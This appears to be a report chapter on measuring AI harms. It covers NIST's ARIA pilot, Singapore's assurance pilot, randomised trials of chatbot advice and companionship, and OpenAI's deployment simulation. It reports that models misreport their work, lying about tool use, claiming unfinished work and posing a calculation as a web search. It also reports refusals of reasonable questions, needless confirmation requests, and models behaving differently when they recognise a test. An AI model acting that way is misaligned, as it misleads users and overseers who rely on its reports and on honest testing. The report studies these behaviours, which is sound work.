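Much of the score depends on the annotators, and whether a chatbot has broken a rule is often a matter of opinion. If someone asks for a cheap vegetarian barbecue and gets a good vegetarian recipe that costs too much, one annotator may see a violation and another a minor flaw. According to Amironesei's slides, *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, NIST tried to deal with this subjectivity by training the annotators, having them apply a common scheme, using their feedback to calibrate their judgements, and adding a second round of review.

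NIST published the count of guardrail violations both before and after calibration.

| Was there a guardrail violation? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| Not reached, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | – |

Among the clear answers, the share of violations fell from 29 per cent to 18 per cent. Calibration may not explain all of the drop, because the number of clear answers also fell, from 630 to 267, and the ones that dropped out may have differed from the rest. If an estimate of harm multiplies the share of violations by other probabilities, using the uncalibrated share makes the estimate 1.6 times as large.

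Neither figure would be a good estimate for ordinary use, because the 508 dialogues include the red teamers' attacks. An evaluator who wants to know how often the meal planner endangers its users would need to use the field tests alone, but Greenberg and colleagues' scores draw on ratings from only 19 field testers, compared with 51 red teamers.

### What the testers did next

The programme's stated aim is to do much more than rate conversations. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) describe the steps between a system's output and its effects: whether people encounter the output, how they understand it, whether they act on it, and what happens to them as a result. They want ARIA to observe directly whether risks materialise, instead of relying on predictions.

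The pilot covered only part of this chain. The questionnaire asked field testers how likely they were to watch the series, prepare the meal or take the trip, with four answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and a space to explain. This is useful because bad advice does little damage if nobody intends to follow it. But people often don't do what they say they will, and nobody recorded whether the testers cooked the meal or whether it made anyone ill. The published scores also leave out the testers' answers about what they intended to do and whether they trusted the chatbot.

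The pilot therefore can't show predictive validity. Without a record of what people ate, NIST can't check whether a score of 6.30 means that more people will eat something they shouldn't. It could have learned a little more by asking the testers a week later what they had done, but with only 19 testers it would probably not have seen even one bad outcome. A larger follow-up would do best to start with minor outcomes, such as wasted ingredients or a missed train, which are common enough to count.

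NIST presents ARIA as a way to develop methods, not as a seal of approval. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, who heads NIST's Information Access Division, explained that a single number is often not enough to describe a complex system, and that the tree lets an evaluator move from the overall score down to particular faults. For the meal planner, the details are more useful than the overall score of 6.30 because they show the developer which scripted questions went wrong. Later versions should let agencies and industries adapt the scores to the risks they are willing to accept.

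In September 2026, a month after its TEVV-Athlon draft, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an application. An organisation that evaluates its own service this way may be able to find out what happened to the people who used it, which would be an advantage over NIST's pilot. The welfare office, for example, could check whether claimants who asked its chatbot about a deadline went on to meet the deadline.

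### Singapore's assurance pilot

NIST's testers used chatbots that developers had submitted for an experiment. Singapore instead arranged tests of applications that hospitals, banks and other organisations had built for their own work or their clients'. In February 2025, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the authority's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 of these organisations with 16 specialist testing firms.

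The pilot, reported in AI Verify Foundation (2025), required each application to be live or about to go live, and to use at least one large language model or a similar model that also handles images or sound. The testing firm had to be independent of whoever built or ran the application, and had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it. Of the 17 applications, nine were in full use, seven were in a trial version or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders. In twelve cases, a person checked or used the output before it led to any action.

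The organisations chose which risks to test, and their choices varied with the work that the application did.

| Application | Organisation | Testing firm | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical reports, with advice on check-ups | Changi General Hospital | Softserve | Wrong facts or wrong advice for a patient |
| Chatbot for travellers | Changi Airport | PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI | Unsafe or invented answers, and refusals of reasonable questions |
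| Health chatbot | Synapxe | AIDX | Content that could harm someone's wellbeing |
| Customer service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities | Fourtitude | AIDX | Offence to religious, cultural or racial sensitivities |
| Draft emails to wealth management clients | Standard Chartered | PwC | Invented claims, and breaches of the rules on investment advice |
| Screening of job candidates | MIND Interview | Fairly AI | Different results by sex and race |
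| Scam and fact checker | Checkmate | Advai | Attackers getting it to label a fraud as genuine |

A general benchmark would have missed most of these concerns. The testing firms used standard question sets for widely shared risks such as toxic content. But no such set can show whether an email follows a particular bank's rules, so the firms usually had to make their own test data. Thirteen of the 17 pairs found this difficult. Even Changi General Hospital, which had real patient records, needed people to relabel some of them before a computer could score the application's answers.

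### What the testing firms learned

The hospital's application reads a patient's medical reports, extracts the key facts and recommends when the patient should next be examined. The obvious test is to compare the final text with what a doctor would have written. Softserve added two checks that help to locate faults. One compared the extracted facts with the correct facts. The other applied the medical guideline's decision rules to the extracted facts and looked at the resulting recommendation. Suppose the application counts two polyps instead of three, but the guideline recommends the same check-up for either number. The recommendation is correct by luck, and testing it alone would miss a counting error that could lead to the wrong recommendation for another patient.

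The AI Verify Foundation uses the same application to warn about standard measures of quality. An automatic score may give every fact in a summary equal weight, but a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps can be useless however good the rest is. NIST's tree has the same weakness. The foundation recommends having a doctor, or someone else who knows the work, help choose the measure and approve it. It also points out that "faithfulness", another common measure, can mean either that the source supports every statement or that the source contradicts none of them. An application that adds a plausible detail of its own would fail under the first definition but could pass under the second.

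Most of the firms used a language model to mark at least some of the answers, because people are too slow and expensive to mark thousands. They found that the model's marking needs to be checked against that of human experts, whose time was hard to get. The firms sell testing, and one of the pilot's aims was to help create a market for it, so the advice to bring in specialists isn't surprising. The advice to have human experts check the model's marking is more convincing, because it makes the firms' own product slower and more expensive.

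Most firms ran only a few hundred test cases, because they had spent much of the available time deciding what to test. That is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. An application that passes all of 300 independent tests could still fail about 1 per cent of the time. For the invented welfare chatbot, which gets 50,000 questions a year about appeal deadlines, that would mean about 500 wrong answers a year.

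The number of tests needed to find rarer faults is easy to underestimate. If each prompt has an independent 0.01 per cent chance of failing, it takes about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. In a guest essay in the foundation's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, but that many prompts would give only a 63 per cent chance. The higher figure strengthens his broader point that testing at random is wasteful when failures are rare.

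Guardrails AI worked with Changi Airport's staff to invent several types of traveller, then had a language model write large numbers of unusual questions in their voices. The airport also counted the questions that the chatbot refused but should have answered. This is a sensible precaution, because a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score on a test of unsafe answers but wouldn't help travellers. But the failure rate among simulated travellers isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use.

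Sixteen of the applications already had users, so the organisations could have compared the test results with what happened in practice, which wasn't possible in NIST's pilot. The foundation similarly recommends watching where staff ignore or overrule an application. But the pairs couldn't use live data during the pilot, and IMDA and the foundation chose not to ask for the test results. Their report therefore describes how the firms tested the applications, but not how well the applications performed. A hospital that logged every correction its doctors made to a summary could later check whether the tests had found the same kinds of error.

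## Trials with human participants

The NIST and Singapore pilots had no comparison group, so they couldn't show whether people would have managed just as well without the applications. A randomised trial can show this because it assigns people at random to use the system or go without it. The two groups should then be alike in age, health, computer skills and anything else that might affect the outcome. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the system is the likely cause.

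*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for such trials, based on practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Nobody has yet checked whether following the whole set makes trials of AI more reliable, but much of the advice is standard in those fields.

### Comparison, length and outcome

The welfare office could compare claimants who use its chatbot with claimants who get no help, or with claimants who ring the telephone line. The first comparison would probably make the chatbot look better. The second is more useful if the chatbot will replace the telephone line.

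Everything else should be the same for both groups. If the chatbot group also gets a redesigned website, the office can't tell which change made the difference. The guidelines also recommend keeping the same version of the model, because a supplier may update it mid-trial, and recording which tools people use. Claimants in the comparison group may well ask another chatbot on their own phones, which would hide part of the effect.

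The trial also has to last long enough. In a single session, people may do better simply because a new tool excites them, and nobody has time to grow dependent on it or lose a skill.

The evaluator should choose one main outcome in advance and register it publicly. Suppose the office measures twelve unrelated outcomes and counts as an effect any result that chance alone would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. If the chatbot has no effect, there is still a 46 per cent chance that at least one outcome will seem to show one. The office should also record harms in the same way for both groups and compare how many people drop out, since people may leave because the system is hurting them.

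### Being offered a system and using it

Many people who are free to use a system never do. Suppose the office sends appeal letters to 20,000 claimants and includes a link to the chatbot in a randomly chosen half. Of the claimants with the link, 5 per cent miss their deadline, compared with 4 per cent of the others. The effect of being offered the chatbot, called the intention-to-treat effect, is therefore a rise of 1 percentage point in missed deadlines.

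If 40 per cent of those with the link used the chatbot, and nobody else did, the whole 1-point difference must come from that 40 per cent, so the effect of using it is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 points. If 15 per cent of the comparison group also found and used the chatbot on their own, the offer raised use by only 25 percentage points, and the estimate becomes 1 ÷ 0.25, or 4 points. Both figures estimate the average effect on people who use the chatbot because of the offer, known as the complier average causal effect.

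The calculation assumes that the link makes no difference to claimants who ignore it. That would be wrong if some of them put off ringing an adviser because they knew the chatbot was there. The guidelines therefore make the effect of the offer the main result and the effect of use a secondary check. The office can also use the effect of the offer to decide whether to put the link in its letters.

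Comparing the claimants who used the chatbot with those who ignored it would be a mistake, because people with complicated cases may be more likely both to seek help and to miss a deadline, regardless of the chatbot's advice.

### How many people a trial needs

When the outcome is something that either happens to a person or doesn't, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

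Here p₁ is the share of people who come to harm in the comparison group, and p₂ is the share in the group with the AI system. The value of a depends on the risk of a false alarm the evaluator accepts, and is 1.96 for the usual 5 per cent. The value of b depends on the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting the effect if it exists, and is 0.84 for 80 per cent power.

To detect a rise in a harm from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, a trial needs 2.8² × [0.0099 + 0.0148] / 0.005², or about 7,700 people in each group. About 77 people in one group and 116 in the other would be expected to come to harm. For a more common harm that rises by the same proportion, from 10 to 15 per cent, about 680 people per group are enough.

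Researchers disagree about which error to guard against. The guidelines recommend cutting the risk of a false alarm to 0.5 per cent for new claims about AI, because early mistakes can mislead a young field. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm when testing whether AI helps people cause serious harm. They keep the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm but ask for at least 95 per cent power to detect a real effect.

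| Trial to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% | People per group |
|---|---|
| 5% false alarms, 80% power | 7,700 |
| 5% false alarms, 95% power | 12,800 |
| 0.5% false alarms, 80% power | 13,100 |
| 0.5% false alarms, 95% power | 19,600 |
| As in the first row, but only half of those offered the system use it | 27,900 |

The figure in the last row is so high because the difference between the groups shrinks to a quarter of a point. For an office deciding whether to launch a chatbot that might cost people money, missing a real harm seems worse than a false alarm, so extra participants are probably better used to increase power.

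A trial that finds no significant difference doesn't show that a system is safe, because the trial may have been too small to detect one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how large an effect would matter, then testing whether the data rule out an effect that large.

### The Oxford trial of medical advice

In February 2026, Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a trial in *Nature Medicine* that lets us compare a model's test results directly with what people achieve using it. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging, according to Reuters (2026), from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. About 1,300 people in the UK had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making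 not improved by AI chatbots*, the control group could use any other resource, such as an internet search.

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that when the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they identified the condition in 95 per cent of cases and recommended the right action in 56 per cent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 35 per cent of cases and chose the right action in about 44 per cent, no better than the control group on either measure.

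The University of Oxford (2026) describes a two-way breakdown in communication. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and the model's replies mixed good recommendations with bad ones. A test that gives the model a complete case description misses the first problem, just as the welfare office's 1,000 questions may miss claimants who forget to mention a partner.

Communication problems don't explain all of the errors. The models alone identified the condition about 60 percentage points more often than people using them did, but chose the right action only 12 points more often. The models alone chose the wrong action in 44% of cases, so even someone who passed on every detail and followed every recommendation would have been wrong that often.

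Bean and colleagues also found that neither standard benchmarks of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. An evaluator who relied on those tests would have expected the chatbots to help.

One weakness is that the participants weren't ill. A person with a real headache knows things about it that a written scenario leaves out, and has more reason to keep asking questions. The result therefore shows how people handle invented cases, and real patients could do better or worse.

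The models were also old by the time the results appeared. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Almost every trial has this problem, because recruiting and following up participants takes months. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how a change in benchmark scores affects what people can do with a model. Evaluators could then forecast the effect of each new version from its scores, and run another trial only as a spot check or when the forecast crosses a danger threshold.

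That approach needs benchmarks that track what people achieve, and the tests in the Oxford trial did not. A score for medical knowledge won't help much if models already answer correctly 95 per cent of the time. A measure of how often a model prompts users for missing symptoms might predict people's results better, but researchers would need trials of many different models to find out.

### Simulated users in place of people

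If programs could convincingly simulate participants, evaluators could repeat a trial for every new model within days. Researchers have therefore compared simulated users with real ones, and most of the differences they have found make the AI look better than it is.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of customer in τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests. The people worked through 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote in similar styles, and showed little of the frustration or vagueness of real people, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with humans. More capable models didn't reliably make more realistic customers, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

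*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also found that simulated users are easier to satisfy than real ones and give much more positive feedback, so a test that uses them will reveal little about how a chatbot handles complaints. Training the simulator on messages from real users may make it more realistic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) extended the comparison to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and concluded that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones. It had only about 40 people in each group, too few to measure small differences between groups.

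A good way to check a simulator is to pair each person with a simulated twin. *PRISM-X* (2026) did this by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographic details and self-described values. In one condition, the twin read the person's conversations with four models and ranked the models. In the other, the twin held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. Comparing the two conditions can show whether a simulator goes wrong in judging conversations or in conducting them.

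*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how researchers often try to validate simulated participants by repeating experiments already run with people. One team compared simulated and human results for 70 survey experiments. But success in such a check may not carry over to the next trial, and evaluators want simulators mostly for new systems, where there is no human result to compare with.

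Simulation is more useful for finding faults before a trial or launch. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India using simulated patients based on real conversations. According to the paper, this reduces the number of failures that reach users, but monitoring after launch is still necessary. The marking of the chatbots' answers was also uncertain. When a chatbot sent a case of vaginal bleeding to a clinician for review instead of to emergency care, the evaluation team called it "one tier below" the right answer, while the clinical lead called it "a miss".

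### A month with a friendly chatbot

Simulated users can't become attached to a chatbot, so the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford used real people to study whether AI that tries to build a relationship changes its users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,534 UK adults. In the main one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 talked to it once and answered more questions a month later.

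The team varied the chatbot's friendliness by changing the internal state of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model. They used pairs of warm and distant replies to train a "steering vector", a list of numbers that makes warm replies more likely when added to that state and less likely when subtracted. Multiplying the vector by –1, –0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 produced five chatbots, from the most distant to the warmest. Steering the model this way kept participants from undoing the experiment by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In tests with simulated requests of this kind, models given only written instructions changed their behaviour by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model changed by less than 0.25.

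Chance also decided whether people talked about their emotional lives or about UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

Participants rated the warm chatbots as more engaging than the distant ones, but the gap fell from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Other effects lasted or grew. Averaged over the month, people with warm chatbots reported 6.0 points more sadness when the week's conversations ended. At the end of the month, they rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher. In the single-session experiment, warmth had no detectable effect on this rating a month later. A one-day trial would therefore have overstated how engaging people find a warm chatbot over time and missed its effect on their intention to seek AI companionship.

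Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from –0.05 to 0.05, and the difference in social health was 0.04 (–0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out anything but small average effects over a month. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when nothing better is known, but a trial designed to detect an effect that large would almost certainly have missed a difference this small.

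Both groups in each comparison used AI every weekday, so the comparisons don't show whether people would have been better off without it. The people who used the chatbot only once come closest to a group without AI, but Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the two experiments.

The team also looked for signs of dependency, which they defined as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23 per cent of participants. But they sorted people into four groups by whether wanting and liking rose or fell, and random drift in the ratings would have put about a quarter of people in this group, so the figure doesn't show how many became dependent. The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence. Warm chatbots produced about one extra case for every 23 people, though the p-value of 0.025 is only suggestive by the guidelines' stricter standard.

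The steering vector also partly addresses the problem of outdated models. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for the same behaviour and found that it was increasing. The median model from 2025 matched a setting of 0.28, and many of the effects in the trial were strongest at 0.5. An evaluator can score a new model the same way and see where it falls on the curve. This method assumes that equally friendly models affect people equally, but a more capable model might also be more enjoyable to talk to.

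### Following a chatbot's advice

The AI Security Institute also tested whether people act on what a chatbot tells them, which NIST's pilot did not test. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. People in eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and those in the ninth talked about hobbies. The chatbots used by the first eight groups differed in their safety instructions, how specific their advice was, and whether they had personal information about the user.

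Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The other two changes made no detectable difference.

The 16-point gap between advice on problems and advice on hobbies is hard to interpret, because trying a new board game and talking to one's manager are different kinds of action. The figures are also self-reported, so some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. A high figure also does not mean that people follow advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

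Discussing a problem left people feeling slightly worse than discussing a hobby, by 0.09 on the team's well-being score. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 and indistinguishable from zero. The trial therefore found no lasting benefit from discussing problems rather than hobbies, but it didn't compare either with not using a chatbot, since every group had talked to one.

The null result for serious harm is weaker. About 6 to 8 per cent of people in each group got noticeably worse on short depression or anxiety questionnaires, with no clear difference between groups. But Luettgau and colleagues did not formally calculate the sample size they needed, and the hobby group had only about 250 people. By the usual standards, the trial could reliably detect a rise from 7 per cent to about 12 per cent, but could easily miss a rise to 9 per cent.

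The trial also had a safeguard that ordinary users of GPT-4o don't have. A second model checked every reply and replaced any it classified as harmful before the participant saw it. This was the right thing to do, but it means the trial couldn't measure how dangerous advice affects people. Human review afterwards found that 0.09 per cent of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and that 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one without the safeguard. An evaluator can use these figures to estimate how often people would receive bad advice.

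Researchers can't ethically try to induce a mental health crisis to test whether a chatbot can cause one. They can study milder effects under supervision, as Kirk and colleagues did with weekly debriefings and a button for reporting harm. For misuse, Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing people on safe tasks that resemble the dangerous one. Researchers would first have to show that results on one safe task explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar safe tasks. This is better than assuming a resemblance, as NIST did with its TV spoilers task. But it could still leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and it wouldn't test whether results on the safe tasks predict results on the dangerous one.

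### Chatbots and loneliness

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, report a trial that tested whether using ChatGPT affects loneliness. They asked 981 people to talk to it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

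Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. Every participant used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused them.

The differences between groups were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used the neutral voice scored 0.04 lower than those who used text, and people who used the expressive voice scored 0.03 lower. Those who discussed personal topics scored 0.03 higher than those who chose their own topics. On a scale from 1 to 5 for emotional dependence on the chatbot, the two voice groups scored 0.07 and 0.11 lower than the text group.

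Even these comparisons aren't purely randomised, because the analysis adjusts for how long people used the chatbot each day. Voice increased use, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one. Adjusting for something the treatment changed means comparing people who may no longer be alike. For example, someone who used text for six minutes a day may have been unusually keen, while someone who used the expressive voice for that long was typical. The analysis would be more convincing if it also compared the groups without this adjustment.

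People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The study didn't randomise how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. A separate twelve-month survey of more than 2,000 people, described by 404 Media, also linked more chatbot use with more loneliness.

Paid participants may differ from people who turn to a chatbot unprompted. In this trial they averaged 5.3 minutes a day when the minimum was five, which suggests that most did little more than required. The results are therefore little evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night. OpenAI tried to fill this gap in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which combines the trial with automated analysis of over 3 million real conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users. Researchers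 can use such records to check whether the behaviour seen in a trial also occurs in ordinary use, but not to determine its effect, because people choose how much to talk.

Comparing a chatbot with human company gives different results from comparing one chatbot with another. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which first-year university students texted every day with either a chatbot designed as an "ideal friend" or a randomly chosen fellow student. Loneliness fell only among those who texted with a person.

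## Forecasting how often a model will misbehave after release

Trials with people take too long to repeat for every new model, but a developer can still forecast how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, which is one factor linking test results to harm. OpenAI does this with deployment simulation, which uses an unreleased model to replay past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with how GPT-5 models behaved after release.

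### Replaying past conversations

The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model. It cuts each one off after one of the user's messages and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. OpenAI fixes the list of behaviours and the grading instructions for each. Another AI model grades the replies, and the share that misbehave becomes the forecast.
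5. After release, OpenAI applies the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

Suppose a user asked the current model to look up a train time. In the simulation, the new model answers the same question. If it claims to have looked up the time but hasn't, the grader counts this as a lie about tool use. If the grader finds 20 such lies in 10,000 replies, the forecast is 200 per 100,000 replies.

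The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate, help with violent crime, or encouraging users to depend emotionally on the chatbot. The other nine concern the model's conduct, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work it hasn't done.

Because the sample is random, nobody has to guess what users will ask. But the earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, and the simulation stops after one new reply, so it can't show how a user would respond. In preliminary experiments, the team also simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement.

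Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, and "temporary chats", which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history. People may well save their most sensitive questions for temporary chats, so the rates might not hold for ChatGPT as a whole.

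### How the forecasts compared with real use

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The team compared it with simulation to see which better predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common with each new model, using nine content categories and three releases. Where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 per cent). With smaller changes included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Across all 20 categories, simulation was right for 84 per cent of the larger changes.

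Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts got wrong were about extremism. No model failed any of the difficult prompts on that topic, so the test couldn't predict an increase or a decrease. Simulation got all three right, which is a real advantage, but on the other 10 cases it got 9 right and Challenging Prompts got 7. A team deciding whether to release a model also can't know in advance which behaviours will change by 1.5 times, so it shouldn't expect 92 per cent accuracy across its whole list of behaviours.

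OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also compared forecast rates with real ones. Across 60 pairs, covering 20 categories and three models, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

A high correlation between forecast and real rates is easy to get, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the latest of the three models, the correlation is 0.88. Using the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, as the forecast gives 0.87.

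Williams and colleagues registered a direct test of whether simulation forecasts better than assuming that nothing changes, and found that it didn't. For GPT-5.4, simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
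|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast of a threefold rise in lying about tools was almost exactly right. But "calculator hacking", in which the model does sums with its browser tool while acting as if it had searched the web, was 21 times more frequent than forecast. The average score depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Excluding fabricated facts would have put simulation ahead of the assumption that nothing changes, while excluding lying about tools would have left it much further behind.

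The nine largest forecasting errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

Simulation was more accurate than assuming the old rate would hold in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a forecast of no change gets worse as the change gets larger. A developer might forecast better by using the old rate unless the simulation shows a large shift, but the team didn't test this rule.

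The GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table are blind to the outcome, but they aren't strictly pre-release forecasts. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and these didn't significantly beat either rival method. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The team later corrected two mistakes that had favoured simulation. In the final analysis, simulation estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the team says this result shouldn't count as confirmatory. For the earlier models, the team did all of the forecasting in retrospect.

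There is less evidence on how well the audit finds new kinds of misbehaviour, because it has been tested on only one case. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found in retrospect that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. It was the only significant new misbehaviour that the team knew of in this ChatGPT traffic.

### Where the errors come from

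A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the live product or because people's conversations have changed since OpenAI took the sample. To separate the two, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the conversations and the model were the same as in real use, any difference in the results had to come from the replay. The team also compared this replay with one that used GPT-5.2's conversations, which showed how much using older conversations affected the results.

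Most of the largest errors came from the replay. If it had matched the live product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the replay's software and ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. That is encouraging, because a faulty replay is easier to fix than a wrong prediction of what people will ask. They haven't yet shown that the fix works on a later ChatGPT release.

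Real rates also drift while a model is in use. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed its instructions to the models during these periods, so the drift may not come from changes in users' behaviour. Whatever the cause, a forecast could be accurate for the two weeks in which the team measured GPT-5.4 and wrong a month later. The team suggests using only the most recent conversations to make forecasts.

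Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, are harder to simulate. An agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. The team therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. The team gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services.

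The team tested the arrangement on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. An AI judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. The simulation fooled the judge 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra material and 49.5 per cent of the time with all of it, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A simulation can fool a judge and still get the rate of misbehaviour wrong, so the stronger evidence is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in the simulation as in the real sessions. The simulation also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the team gives no real rates for GPT-5.5 to compare with the forecast.

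### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have ChatGPT's records, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to find out roughly which failures are common, but would often be wrong about which model misbehaves less.

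Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misconduct from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models unusually well, because it consists of conversations with earlier ones. It may not work as well for other companies' models, and those companies would need to compare the forecasts with their own records to find out.

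OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post that the most informative evidence often depends on data that only developers hold. A developer can therefore choose which forecasts to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the work. OpenAI has begun to give some outsiders access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, the research organisation Transluce describes a six-week arrangement for its staff to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests on site, which look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. An outside reviewer could add a lot by checking a forecast before release and then comparing it with the actual rate of misbehaviour.

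### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts badly if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. This can happen when the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Replaying real conversations helps because they contain few signs of a test.

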